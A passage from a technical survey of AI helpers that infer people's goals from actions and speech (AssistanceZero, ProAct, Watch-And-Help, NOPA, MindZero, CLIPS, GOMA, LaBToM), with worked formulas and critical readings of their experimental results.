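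The comparison with fine-tuning is less decisive than it looks from the ratings. The fine-tuned helper had only nine recorded sessions of the human expert to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated person as often as needed. The researchers did try 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned helper. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and the model learns to earn high ratings. They argue that it would be hard to apply here because people can't easily judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful. The experiment therefore does not show that assistance games beat the full method used to train language models.

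AssistanceZero also solves only part of an assistance game. It trains with a simulated person whose way of acting is fixed, so it solves an assistance POMDP and does not work out how the person should adapt to it. The players cannot talk, so when it is unsure of the goal, it can wait but cannot ask. The person always sees the blueprint and the blocks, so the game does not test whether a helper can notice when the person has a false belief.

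### Keeping the person's options open

Instead of inferring the goal, a helper might increase the person's *empowerment*, roughly the range of outcomes she can bring about by her own actions. If each action has only one possible result, one measure of empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states she can reach. Opening a door that lets her reach eight rooms instead of four raises her empowerment from 2 to 3, whichever room she wants.

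Keeping a person's options open is useful when the helper has little evidence about her goal and can easily remove an obstacle. It also discourages the helper from doing things she could not undo. But it gives the helper no reason to prefer the door she is walking towards over any other door that leads to as many rooms. It can also work against her when she wants fewer options. If she wants to throw out old bottles, a helper that counts everything she could still do with them may try to keep them.

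Empowerment also does not account for what she believes. Suppose she thinks her cup is in the drawer, but it is in the cupboard. Telling her where it is does not add to the states she could reach, because she can already open the cupboard, but she still needs the information.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses assistance games in which the helper must act now but will learn the goal later. The best policy balances the reward expected under the helper's current estimate of the goal against the helper's ability to serve a range of possible goals later. This protects the helper's ability to assist the person, whereas empowerment protects what the person can do alone. Q_MDP also keeps goals within reach when giving them up would lose a lot of reward, but it gives little weight to goals with low estimated probability and none to goals missing from its list.

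### Acting from the structure of the task

*ProAct* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues against helpers that predict a person's next action and then do it for her. If she is about to tie a full rubbish bag, a robot that reaches for the same bag gets in her way. It could instead fetch a new bag, which doesn't require the old one to be tied first.

ProAct-Helper uses a *task graph*, which records which steps must come before others and which can proceed in parallel. Independent branches of the graph are called threads. The researchers wrote graphs for 75 tasks with the help of language models, checked them by hand, and collected 5,383 videos of people doing the tasks. The system recognises the task and the current step from video and predicts the person's next steps. It then chooses a step for the robot from the predicted steps that the graph allows, keeping the robot and the person on separate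 threads as far as possible.

It measures how mixed each thread is by its entropy:

H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the thread's completed steps that the person did. If she has done two steps on one thread and the robot adds a third, q is 2/3 and H is 0.64, using natural logarithms. If the robot starts a new thread instead, each thread has only one worker and H is 0 for both. ProAct-Helper averages H over the threads, weighted by the number of steps done on each, and picks the action with the lowest average.

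In 36% of single decisions from video, the larger version of ProAct-Helper chose a step that the person would otherwise have done. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models tested, did so in 12%. Much of this lead may come from better recognition, because the researchers had trained only ProAct-Helper on these tasks.

They tested the choice of action separately by simulating whole tasks and giving each method the person's true sequence of steps. ProAct-Helper and a simple greedy rule each saved the person 9.9 steps per task, compared with about six for the language models. ProAct-Helper's entropy rule divided the work more cleanly, with 34% of the robot's actions on a different thread from the person's latest step, compared with 28% for the greedy rule. That may make the robot less of a nuisance, but no one worked with it in these tests, and the people in the videos could not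 object to its help or change their plans.

ProAct-Helper also relies on a goal. It has to identify which of the 75 tasks is under way, and the task graph then supplies the goal and the ways of reaching it. This suits tasks such as changing a rubbish bag, where nearly everyone needs the same steps. AssistanceZero uses the same kind of regularity when it digs a foundation, which requires little knowledge of the particular house. But a task graph for serving lunch would allow a plate on either table, so the helper would still need information about which table the person prefers.

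Deciding when to help also remains difficult. The larger version of ProAct-Helper intervened in 34.5% of the situations where no help was needed, and failed to intervene in 13.2% of those where help was needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fewer of the situations where help was needed, at 9.2%, but intervened in 77.4% of the others.

The system also did worse with unfamiliar people. The researchers trained a smaller version on videos of four people and tested it on a fifth. Its F1 score for recognising the task was 64, compared with 95 when the training data included all five people. Its score for recognising the current step fell from 90 to 35, so a robot using the graph would often have started from the wrong place in it.

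## How well do goal-inferring helpers work in simulated homes?

AssistanceZero learned to help with one activity, building a house. A helper in a home would have to help with many, such as setting a table and filling a fridge, which involve different objects and places. Between 2021 and 2026, studies by overlapping groups of researchers tested helpers on such chores in simulated apartments. Each study gave the helpers less information about what the person wanted than the one before.

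### Watching first, helping later

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) divides the helper's task into two stages. The helper first watches a recording of a simulated person doing a chore. It then joins her in a different apartment, where she has the same goal, and tries to finish the chore with her in as few steps as possible.

A goal is a list of relations with counts, such as any two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. The goals come from five activities: setting the table, putting groceries in the fridge, preparing a simple meal, washing dishes, and reading with a snack or drink. The person and the helper each see only part of the apartment. The person keeps beliefs about where the things she can't see are, and replans after every step so she can react to what the helper has done.

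A neural network infers the goal from the recording by estimating how many times each of 30 possible relations appears in the goal. On 100 goals outside its training data, 85% of the relations it predicted were correct (precision), and it found 96% of the correct ones (recall). A version given only the final scene reached 79% precision and 75% recall. The final scene is less informative because it doesn't show whether the person put a plate on the table or the plate was already there.

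The researchers measured how much time a helper saved by its speedup:

speedup = steps alone / steps with help − 1

A speedup of 0 means that the helper saved no time, and a speedup of 1 means that it halved the number of steps.

Helpers that planned their actions did best, saving time even when they had to infer the person's goal. When given a random goal, the same planner got in the way and often undid what the person had just done. Such conflicts arose in 40% of all episodes and 65% of those about groceries or meals. A helper that acted at random did not significantly change how long the person took. When it did help, it was mainly because it had opened a container and let her see what was inside. Puig and colleagues point out that a helper can also give the person a false belief, for example by moving something she has already seen.

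In a second test, each goal combined two activities, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes. Precision fell to 68% and recall to 64%. The best helper achieved an average speedup of 0.21, meaning a task that takes 100 steps alone would take about 83 with help. But the person finished 88.6% of the tasks within the 250-step limit with the helper, compared with 95.4% alone.

In the human experiments in *Watch-And-Help*, six people did 30 of the tasks alone, and twelve others then worked with one of three helpers in 90 trials. The helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated person, and people's ratings of them agreed with the measured performance. But people coped better than the simulated person with the helper that had a random goal. When it kept undoing one part of the job, they moved on to another, whereas the simulated person kept competing with it. Tests with simulated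 people may therefore exaggerate the harm a misguided helper does.

### Inferring the goal while helping

A real home seldom offers a full demonstration of the chore in advance. A helper that fixes its view of the goal before it starts also cannot learn from being corrected. *NOPA*, by several of the same researchers, introduced a harder test called Online Watch-And-Help, in which the helper has no recording and must infer the goal while it helps. The goals come from five types of task:

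| Task | What the person wants | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set table | 1–3 each of plates, forks and one kind of glass, on the kitchen table or coffee table | 12 |
| Load dishwasher | 3–7 items of four kinds | 315 |
| Stock fridge | 3–7 items of four kinds | 315 |
| Prepare meal | 1–3 each of salmon, apples, and either cupcakes or puddings, in one of three places | 18 |
| Get snacks | A remote control, a condiment and crisps on the coffee table | 1 |

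The method, also called NOPA, repeats the following loop:

1. A neural network compares the apartment at the start with the apartment now and proposes 20 goals.
2. For each goal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps.
3. When the person acts, NOPA checks whether her action appears in each predicted plan, and drops the hypotheses that it does not fit.
4. NOPA lists the relations in the remaining goals and plans as possible subgoals, calculates a value for each, and picks the highest.
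5. The helper takes the first action towards that subgoal. If no hypotheses are left, or the 15 steps have run out, the network proposes 20 new goals.

Reducing hundreds of goals to 20 keeps inverse planning fast. The network compares only the start with the present because it was trained on episodes in which the person worked alone. With a helper around, changes happen in a different order, but the overall difference remains informative.

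In one episode, the person was setting the kitchen table for three. When she walked towards the dishwasher, NOPA dropped the goals involving the nearby apples and salmon. At step 8 she took a fork. NOPA inferred that she was setting a table for at least one person, and the helper, until then idle, went to fetch a plate. At step 10 she headed for the kitchen table, which showed where she was setting the places. The number of places became clear only after she had done more.

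NOPA drops a hypothesis that fails to match the observed actions, whereas SIPS lowers its weight. One odd action can therefore make NOPA drop a hypothesis with the right goal. That goal may survive in other hypotheses that predict different plans, and if it is lost, the network can propose it again later.

### What a subgoal is worth

NOPA gives each possible subgoal e the value

V(e) = w₁ · p(e) · max(L_person − L_helper, 0) − w₂ · L_helper − w₃ · (added disorder)

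p(e) is the share of the remaining hypotheses that include the subgoal. L_person and L_helper are the numbers of steps the person and the helper would each need to achieve it. The first term is the time the helper can expect to save, and the second is the helper's own effort. The last term is how much further the apartment would be from its original state.

Suppose both weights in the first two terms are 1, as they were in the experiments, and the disorder is the same for two subgoals:

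| Subgoal | Probability | Person's steps | Helper's steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate on the table | 0.9 | 30 | 8 | 0.9 × 22 − 8 = 11.8 |
| Wine glass on the table | 0.4 | 40 | 6 | 0.4 × 34 − 6 = 7.6 |

NOPA chooses the plate because the person is much more likely to need it, even though the helper could fetch the glass sooner and the glass would save more steps if she wanted it. The planner looks only 15 steps ahead, and NOPA assigns a value of 100 to anything the person would do later. This favours jobs that she is not about to do herself, which also keeps the helper out of her way.

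The helper uses the same formula to decide when to wait. Leaving things as they are has a value of 0, so the plate is worth fetching only if 22 × p exceeds 8, or p is above 0.36. The experiments used a weight of 5 for disorder, so if moving the plate adds 1 unit of disorder, p must be above 0.59.

It also explains why NOPA sometimes hands things over. If the person has taken two forks, she probably wants two plates as well, but the hypotheses may differ on which table she will use. Each table then appears in the predicted plans for only some hypotheses, while "the person is holding a plate" appears in the plans for nearly all of them and so has a higher p. The helper therefore brings her the plates, the same action Q_MDP chose in the earlier plate example.

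Once an object turns out to be unnecessary, returning it reduces the disorder, so the last term becomes positive. A return that takes three steps and removes 1 unit of disorder has a value of 5 − 3 = 2, so the helper tidies up if it has nothing more useful to do.

A weakness in the formula is that p(e) depends on how many hypotheses are left. If only one of the 20 remains, each of its subgoals has a probability of 1, even if the person's behaviour doesn't justify such confidence.

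### NOPA against simpler helpers

The researchers tested NOPA on 100 episodes in two apartments that were not in its training data, running each episode three times. It achieved a higher speedup than any of these alternatives:

- a planner that always pursued the network's most probable goal,
- a helper that made a plan for each of NOPA's hypotheses and took the commonest first action,
- a version of empowerment that drew 20 goals at random and chose the subgoal they most often had in common,
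- a planner that picked one random goal at the start.

Empowerment gave only a small speedup. An oracle helper, which used the same planner but knew the true goal, reached a speedup of 1.29, cutting 100 steps to about 44. The paper shows NOPA's speedup in a bar chart but doesn't give the number.

NOPA did worse when it proposed goals at random instead of drawing them from the network, and when it kept proposed goals that the person's actions contradicted. Considering several goals instead of relying on the most probable one helped more when the network had trained on 300 episodes than on 6,000, as one would expect, since a poorly trained network is wrong more often.

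Without the term for disorder, NOPA was almost as fast but made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment. Speedup barely reflects these changes, although a resident would have to clean up after them.

Ten people with no experience of the system controlled the person in 40 trials on ten of the test episodes. In some trials they worked alone, and in the rest they worked with NOPA, with the planner using the most probable goal, or with the planner using a random goal. The ranking was again the same as with the simulated person. NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly between real people and the simulated person (p = 0.40), but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

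NOPA assumes that both agents see the whole apartment, which avoids a difficulty that the 2021 test included. If the person wrongly thought a wine glass was in the left cupboard, her walk there would not match the planner's prediction, and NOPA might drop the correct goal just when she needed help. The researchers named partial observation as a next step.

### Learning without being told the goal

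NOPA's network learned from episodes labeled with goals that the researchers had set. MindZero, Zhang and colleagues' method for training a small language model to propose weighted hypotheses about a person's mind, needs no such labels. During training, the model writes 32 answers for each situation, and the algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward for a set of hypotheses is

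R = Σ qᵢ · log[P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

where mᵢ is a hypothesis and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. The square brackets contain the likelihood and the prior from Bayes' rule, so the first sum is high when the model puts most of its probability on plausible goals that explain the actions. The second part is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for staying uncertain.

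Suppose the likelihood times the prior is 0.04 for "she is setting the table" and 0.01 for "she is loading the dishwasher". The table compares three answers, using natural logarithms.

| Probabilities given | First sum | Entropy bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −3.22 | 0 | −3.22 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | −3.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −3.91 | 0.69 | −3.22 |

The middle answer gets the highest reward and matches what Bayes' rule gives for these two hypotheses. Without the bonus, the first answer would get the highest reward, and the model would learn to be certain on weak evidence. The model can increase its reward further by proposing better hypotheses. If it replaced the dishwasher hypothesis with one whose likelihood times prior was 0.03, the best possible reward would rise to −2.66.

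The prior keeps the model from inferring implausible goals just because they fit a person's actions. A goal that includes every object in the apartment makes almost any action likely, because the person has a reason to pick up anything. But that goal has a very low prior probability, as does the goal of putting an apple in the dishwasher.

The method still needs a likelihood, which a planner supplies in a simple grid world. In the household tests, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, estimates both the likelihood and the prior, so the small model learns from the larger model's estimates of what behaviour is sensible. After training, the small model works without the larger one.

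### Time saved in the household test

Zhang and colleagues trained household models on only 20 episodes (968 steps) and tested them on 16 others from Online Watch-And-Help. Every model passed its hypotheses to NOPA's subgoal planner, so the models differed only in how they inferred goals. GPT-5.2 and the other large models had to answer without a separate reasoning stage, because a helper has to decide at every step.

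| Model | Speedup before training | Speedup with MindZero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | – |

With MindZero, a four-billion-parameter model did about as well as Gemini-3-Flash. Its lead of 1.4 percentage points over 16 episodes is too small to rank the two. The model also did better than Qwen3-235B, which had judged its answers in training, and used less than a fifth of the computation. This may be because judging whether actions fit a goal is easier than proposing the right goals at every step.

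The smallest Llama model gained little. It could not write its hypotheses in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on answers from the untrained 8B model. They suspect it picked up the poor quality of those answers along with the format.

The ablations used Qwen3-4B. Removing the prior reduced speedup from 19.1% to 17.0%. Limiting the model to a single hypothesis reduced it to 10.3%, because an early guess about a person who has only walked to a cupboard is often wrong. Removing the entropy bonus reduced it to 5.2%, probably because, as in the worked example, training without the bonus rewards the model for putting all its probability on one goal.

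### Questions and the grid world

Zhang and colleagues also tested MindZero on the MMToM-QA questions, where it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 42.8% to 72.7%. ThoughtTracing and AutoToM each raised it to about 55% and needed about 22 and 14 times as much computation as MindZero, respectively. The researchers left both methods out of the assistance tests because they were too slow. The best MindZero model scored 77.8% on these questions, below AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash at 80.2%.

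The most accurate MindZero model, Llama 3.2 3B, helped least in the household test, while Qwen3-4B, the least accurate of the three, helped most. This reversal resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, but it is weak evidence of such a gap because the researchers trained the models separately for each task and the format problem affected only assistance.

The grid world has 10 by 10 squares and eight coloured objects. The simulated person wants to put two particular objects next to each other, and the helper must work out which two, then fetch one. The models acting as helpers also had to interpret an image of the grid. Two MindZero models, with four and eight billion parameters, achieved speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% respectively, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash achieved 0.0%.

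The large models didn't help because their predictions kept changing. The helper turned towards one object, then another, and the task ended before it had picked anything up. Gemini-3-Flash answered 68% of two-option questions about the same grid world correctly, so it could sometimes tell what the person wanted, but a helper that has to walk somewhere also needs its predictions to stay fairly stable.

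But the comparison was not quite fair. MindZero's instructions included a rule that the person always picks up the nearer object first, and required each hypothesis to list the objects in that order. The untrained models did not get this constraint. The order is useful to the helper's planner, which tries to fetch the object the person will not go for. Some of MindZero's lead may come from this hint, and testing every model with it would show how much.

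### Twelve people and four chores

In the MindZero study, twelve university students controlled the person in four household tasks, alone and with different helpers. The table gives the speedup for each task.

| Task | Steps alone | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MindZero | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 23.7% | 37.5% | 38.4% |
| 5 | 47 | −18.5% | 7.6% | 21.6% |
| 8 | 47 | 9.2% | 15.5% | 7.6% |
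| 13 | 114 | −3.9% | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| Average | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

MindZero beat the untrained model on all four tasks, and the untrained model slowed people down on two of them. This is good evidence that the training helps the model assist real people, not just simulated ones, at least on chores like these.

The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The published standard errors match the variation between the four task averages, which suggests that the test compared only four pairs of averages. A test that small could detect only a large and consistent difference, so Gemini-3-Flash could still be clearly more helpful than MindZero, or the two could be equally helpful.

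### Why the speedups of NOPA and MindZero are not comparable

NOPA and MindZero use the same formula for speedup, so MindZero's 19.1% would be 0.19 on the scale where the oracle in the NOPA experiments reached 1.29. The tests differed, however, so the ratio of these figures, about 15%, doesn't show how much of the possible speedup MindZero achieved. Zhang and colleagues used 16 test episodes instead of 100, and four types of task instead of five, leaving out snacks. They also describe their household test as partially observable, whereas the person in NOPA's experiments could see everything. That difference changes how long the person takes alone and how much time a helper can save.

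The experiments did not include an oracle, a helper that knows the goal, which would have shown how much time a perfect guess could save. They also did not include NOPA as a baseline. The tested method reused NOPA's subgoal planner but not its proposal network or its way of dropping hypotheses, so the results don't show which method infers goals better. A simple, direct test would run both methods and an oracle on the same episodes with the same subgoal planner.

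Zhang and colleagues say that they trained and tested in different apartments, but their appendix lists apartment 3 for both. Unless that is a misprint, some test episodes took place in an apartment used in training.

### Familiar chores and missing beliefs

Both systems benefit from information about what kind of goal to expect. NOPA does not receive the type of task, but its network was trained on goals from the same five types. MindZero's instructions list the five possible types and specify that every object goes to the same place. The model can choose only from 11 kinds of object and five places. Neither system could fully represent the goal of a person who wanted to water the plants, or to set the table while putting groceries away. Inference became much less accurate when the 2021 test mixed activities, but the later tests dropped such goals.

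These helpers also infer little about what the person believes. MindZero's reward allows hypotheses about beliefs, and the model answers questions about beliefs in MMToM-QA. But in the household assistance test, the model is instructed to infer only the person's overall goal. The instructions also list what is in the apartment, including the contents of the closed fridge and cupboards. So the helper can be told that a cupboard is empty, but its hypotheses can't include the person's belief that there is a plate inside.

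## What do instructions and dialogue add to watching?

NOPA's helper had to work out from a person's movements that she was laying a table, and for how many people. She could have told it both in one sentence. But people leave out what they expect a listener to work out from the situation. Someone who says "Can you hold that door?" usually means the door she is walking towards, not the one she has just passed, although the words fit both. A helper that considers words and movements together can use each to clarify the other.

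### Speech as a summary of a plan

CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) is the 2024 system by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that adds the likelihood of a person's words to inverse planning. It models what the person does in four steps:

1. She chooses a goal and plans for both herself and the helper, as if she controlled both. Her plan is Boltzmann-rational.
2. At any step she may speak. If she does, she looks ahead in the plan and picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as fetching a plate but not walking to the cupboard.
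3. She selects a few of these actions at random. They form a command.
4. She puts the command into words.

A language model covers only the last step. Given a command and some examples of commands with matching sentences, it estimates how likely the person's exact words would be. Several commands could lead to the same words, so CLIPS adds them up:

P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

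CLIPS updates the probability of each goal using both the person's words and her actions. The helper then uses Q_MDP to pick the action with the lowest expected cost. Because the person plans for both of them, CLIPS does not need to model what she thinks the helper thinks, which makes the assistance game much easier to solve.

In one test problem, the person sets out three plates and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many. The table shows the calculation for four of the possible goals, using made-up likelihoods and equal priors.

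| Goal | Likelihood of laying three plates | Likelihood of the words | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plates only | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Two places with cutlery | 0.01 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Three places with cutlery | 0.3 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Four places with cutlery | 0.3 | 0.1 | 24% |

The plates nearly rule out a table for two, and the request nearly rules out a table without cutlery. The table could still be for four, but someone who needed another plate would often have asked for that too. The helper should therefore bring three forks and three knives, which a table for four would need anyway.

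An instruction can also ask for too little. In another problem, the person asks for one red key when she needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both.

### Why the helper's own actions are not evidence

An outside observer watching two people cooperate can learn about their goal from what both of them do. But if a helper infers the goal from its own actions as well as the person's, its conclusions can lead it not to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier work on cooperation had helpers reason this way.

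Suppose the person is laying the table either for one, which she can easily do alone, or for eight, and her movements so far fit both equally well. Her joint plan would have the helper stand still at each step with probability 0.9 if she were laying it for one, and 0.2 if for eight. The helper has stood still for three steps because it was unsure what to do. If it counts this as evidence, the weights become 0.9³ = 0.729 for one and 0.2³ = 0.008 for eight. It is now 99% sure that she is laying the table for one and doesn't need help, so it keeps standing still and becomes even surer.

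The helper chose its actions without knowing the person's plan, so it is a mistake to treat them as if they came from that plan. CLIPS avoids this with the do-operator, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Writing do(action) means that something outside the model set the action, so the action carries no information about its usual causes. CLIPS therefore replaces the probability of both agents' actions in the formula with the probability of the person's actions alone. The probability that she is laying the table for eight then stays at one half.

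The helper still takes the effects of its actions into account. If it unlocks a door and the person it is helping walks through, that is evidence about her goal. Her reaction when the helper does nothing is also evidence, for instance if she stops and waits for it to bring a plate.

### How much the words helped

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a two-player version of the maze with keys and gems, and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, the household simulator that *Watch-And-Help* used. The maze had four possible goals, and the household problems had six to twelve, such as preparing a stew or setting out wine and glasses. The researchers scripted the person's first actions and her instructions, and a simulated person then finished the task with the helper. They also asked 100 people to judge which gems the person in the maze was likely to want and which keys or doors the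 helper should deal with.

They compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only movements, and with a literal listener that carried out the instruction without considering the person's goal. In the maze, they also tested GPT-4V. For each method, the table shows the average probability it gave to the true goal, the person's effort relative to her effort with CLIPS, and the correlation with the average human judgement.

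| Method | True goal, maze | True goal, home | Her effort, maze | Her effort, home | Agreement on goals | Agreement on help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.46 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal listener | – | – | 1.58 | 1.54 | – | 0.47 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |

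No method could reach a probability of 1, because in some problems even all the evidence did not determine the goal. The human judges averaged 0.67 in the maze. CLIPS also agreed with the average judgement more closely than a typical individual judge did (0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help).

Instructions add less to watching than these tests suggest, because every helper stopped updating its view of the goal once the person had given her instructions. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the movements-only helper keep watching, the joint plan went from 68% longer than that of CLIPS to 15% longer in the maze, and from 30% longer to 3% longer in the home. CLIPS gained almost nothing from continuing to watch in the maze. In the home, its plans became 12% longer on average, because in one problem the helper and the simulated person kept reacting to each other without making progress. An instruction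 therefore mainly lets the helper identify the goal sooner, which matters most when an early mistake is serious, such as using up a key on the wrong door.

The problems were also small enough for CLIPS to consider every goal and every command, and the designers decided in advance which actions were worth mentioning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect the method to fail with many more goals unless it considers only a sample of them. CLIPS also doesn't model the person's own beliefs, so if she asked for a key that was no longer where she thought, it could not represent her mistake.

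### Newer models on the same kind of maze

Newer models replaced GPT-4V long ago. It often misread the picture, inventing labels for objects or missing which gems were behind doors, so its scores are weak evidence about whether it could combine words with actions.

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested later models on an expanded set of two-player mazes. Their system, LIRAS, uses a language model to write a formal description of the game and the player, then infers mental states by inverse planning. For inferences about goals, OpenAI's o3 correlated with human judgements at 0.81, LIRAS at 0.78 and GPT-4o at 0.36. The judgements of one half of the human judges correlated with those of the other half at only 0.73, so o3 and LIRAS did about as well as anyone could. The researchers did not run CLIPS or test whether the models could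 help, but the result shows that a general-purpose model can infer goals in this kind of maze.

The same model, o3, was less reliable on other problems. When the instructions changed the rules so that a key could open several doors, its correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.75 for LIRAS. On the food-truck problems, its correlations were 0.52 for beliefs and 0.45 for desires, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for LIRAS. Because o3 is now an old model, these figures may understate what current models can do.

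### When the helper should speak

CLIPS interprets what a person says but never speaks to her. In a real home, the helper may have seen something the person needs to know, but telling her everything it has seen would annoy her. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024), short for goal-oriented mental alignment, proposes a rule for choosing what to say, which is to correct only those differences between two agents' beliefs that affect what they will do next.

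The helper keeps its own beliefs about where things are, along with several guesses about what the person believes and wants. It updates the guesses using what she could see and what either of them has said. At each step it considers telling her a fact, asking her for one, or staying silent:

- value of telling = KL(her plan if she knew the fact ‖ her plan now) − C
- value of asking = KL(the helper's plan if it knew the fact ‖ its plan now) − C
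- value of silence = 0

C is the penalty for sending a message. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of her actions after the message are from those before it. It equals Σ p × log(p/q), where p is an action's probability after the message and q is its probability before, and it is 0 if the message would change nothing. The helper picks the option with the highest value and mentions only facts it is nearly certain of.

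In one test episode, the person needs plates and opens the fridge, while the helper knows that the plates are on the coffee table. Suppose it expects her to continue searching the fridge with probability 0.8 and to go to the coffee table with probability 0.2. If she knew about the plates, these would be 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.2) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.8) = 1.34

With a message cost of 0.5, telling her where the plates are is worth 0.84, so the helper tells her. Mentioning the location of a wine glass she doesn't need would be worth −0.5, because it wouldn't change her plan, so the helper says nothing. It also says nothing if she already knows where the plates are.

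This rule rewards a change of plan whether or not the new plan is better. If she were about to take a plate from one shelf, a message sending her to an equally good plate on another could score highly without saving her any steps. Ying and colleagues describe the measure as a stand-in for the effect on the task, which is hard to estimate directly. A better but slower rule would compare how many steps each message would save her.

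### GOMA against a talkative helper and a language model

Ying and colleagues simulated 25 household scenarios in which each agent could see only part of the apartment. The simulated person asked for some of what she needed and answered questions. With GOMA as the helper, the pair finished in about 20 steps on average, a speedup of 0.56 over the person working alone. GOMA was significantly faster (p < 0.01) than a silent helper, a helper that mentioned random objects whose location the person didn't know, and CoELA, a language-model agent from 2023. The size of its lead is hard to judge because the paper plots the other speedups without giving the numbers.

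CoELA sent about three messages per episode, all about its own part of the job. After the person asked it to find a fork, it reported finding one in a cabinet, but it never mentioned seeing other things she was still looking for. The random talker sent over five messages, and enough of them happened to be useful that it did slightly better than sending none.

That small advantage disappeared with real people. Twelve participants each did one task alone and one with each of the four helpers, for 60 trials in all. They stopped paying attention to the random talker after too many irrelevant remarks, and it did no better than the silent helper. GOMA again gave the largest speedup and got the best ratings. CoELA inferred goals by the same method as GOMA, but participants felt that only GOMA understood what they wanted. They could judge a helper's understanding only from what it said and did, and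 CoELA never talked about their needs. Because each person did only one trial with each helper, the study can support this ranking but not a precise estimate of the benefit.

A second set of tests used the cooking game Overcooked. The agents worked in separate rooms, and food went cold if one of them finished too early. Each helper received a total penalty for actions, messages and cold food. A helper that reported every completed step and regularly asked about progress had a penalty of 72, while a silent helper had 65, so routine messages were worse than none. GOMA had a penalty of 58.

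GOMA initially models the person as having no idea where anything is. This suits someone who is ignorant better than someone who already held a mistaken belief when the helper arrived. GOMA's messages are also limited to the state of objects. CoELA's failures are those of a system that is now three years old.

### What "might" and "must" reveal

People often say how sure they are. A helper that records both "the cup might be in the drawer" and "the cup must be in the drawer" as "cup in drawer" loses the difference in certainty. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) model such statements with a system called LaBToM, which translates each sentence into a condition on the probability that someone assigns to a claim. "Might" requires a probability of at least 0.20, "likely" 0.70, "believes" 0.75 and "must"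 0.95.

LaBToM then checks the condition against beliefs inferred from the person's actions. Suppose a helper considers three hypotheses: she thinks there is a 90%, 50% or 10% chance that the cup is in the drawer. From her movements, it gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Statement about her | Hypotheses that satisfy it | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the cup might be in the drawer | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.8 |
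| She believes the cup is in the drawer | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| She thinks the cup must be in the drawer | None | 0 |

To compare its answers with human ratings, LaBToM also adjusts them so that a statement with no evidence for or against it scores 0.5.

Forty-two people watched a player search boxes for keys and wrote sentences about what the player believed. About 200 others rated a selection of these sentences as the player moved. In one scenario, the player walks away from box 3, and the raters' scores and LaBToM's estimates both make it fairly likely that she believes the box is empty. She then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3. The scores and estimates drop sharply for the claim that she *now* believes box 3 is empty, but only somewhat for the claim that she believed it at the start. The second claim becomes less likely because she may have tried box 2 first just because it seemed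 a better option.

LaBToM's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the best set-up of GPT-4o, which often gave high scores to statements that people found implausible. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version that assumed the player knew where the keys were, which is equivalent to the model that Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same ratings, which favors LaBToM, but they report that it kept its lead even when they chose the settings to make it do badly.

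LaBToM does not help anyone, but a helper could use its translation in reverse, treating "it must be in the drawer" as evidence that the speaker gives the drawer a probability of at least 0.95. LaBToM's raters judged sentences about somebody else, though, and people may use words like "must" and "might" differently about themselves, for instance saying "might" out of politeness when they are sure.

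### When the helper should ask

GOMA can ask where the plates are but not how many people are coming to dinner. CLIPS can't ask anything, because its planning method, Q_MDP, assigns no value to getting an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name adding questions as the next step. Requests such as "clean the room", like many requests for computer code, leave out so much that an assistant may never learn the rest by watching.

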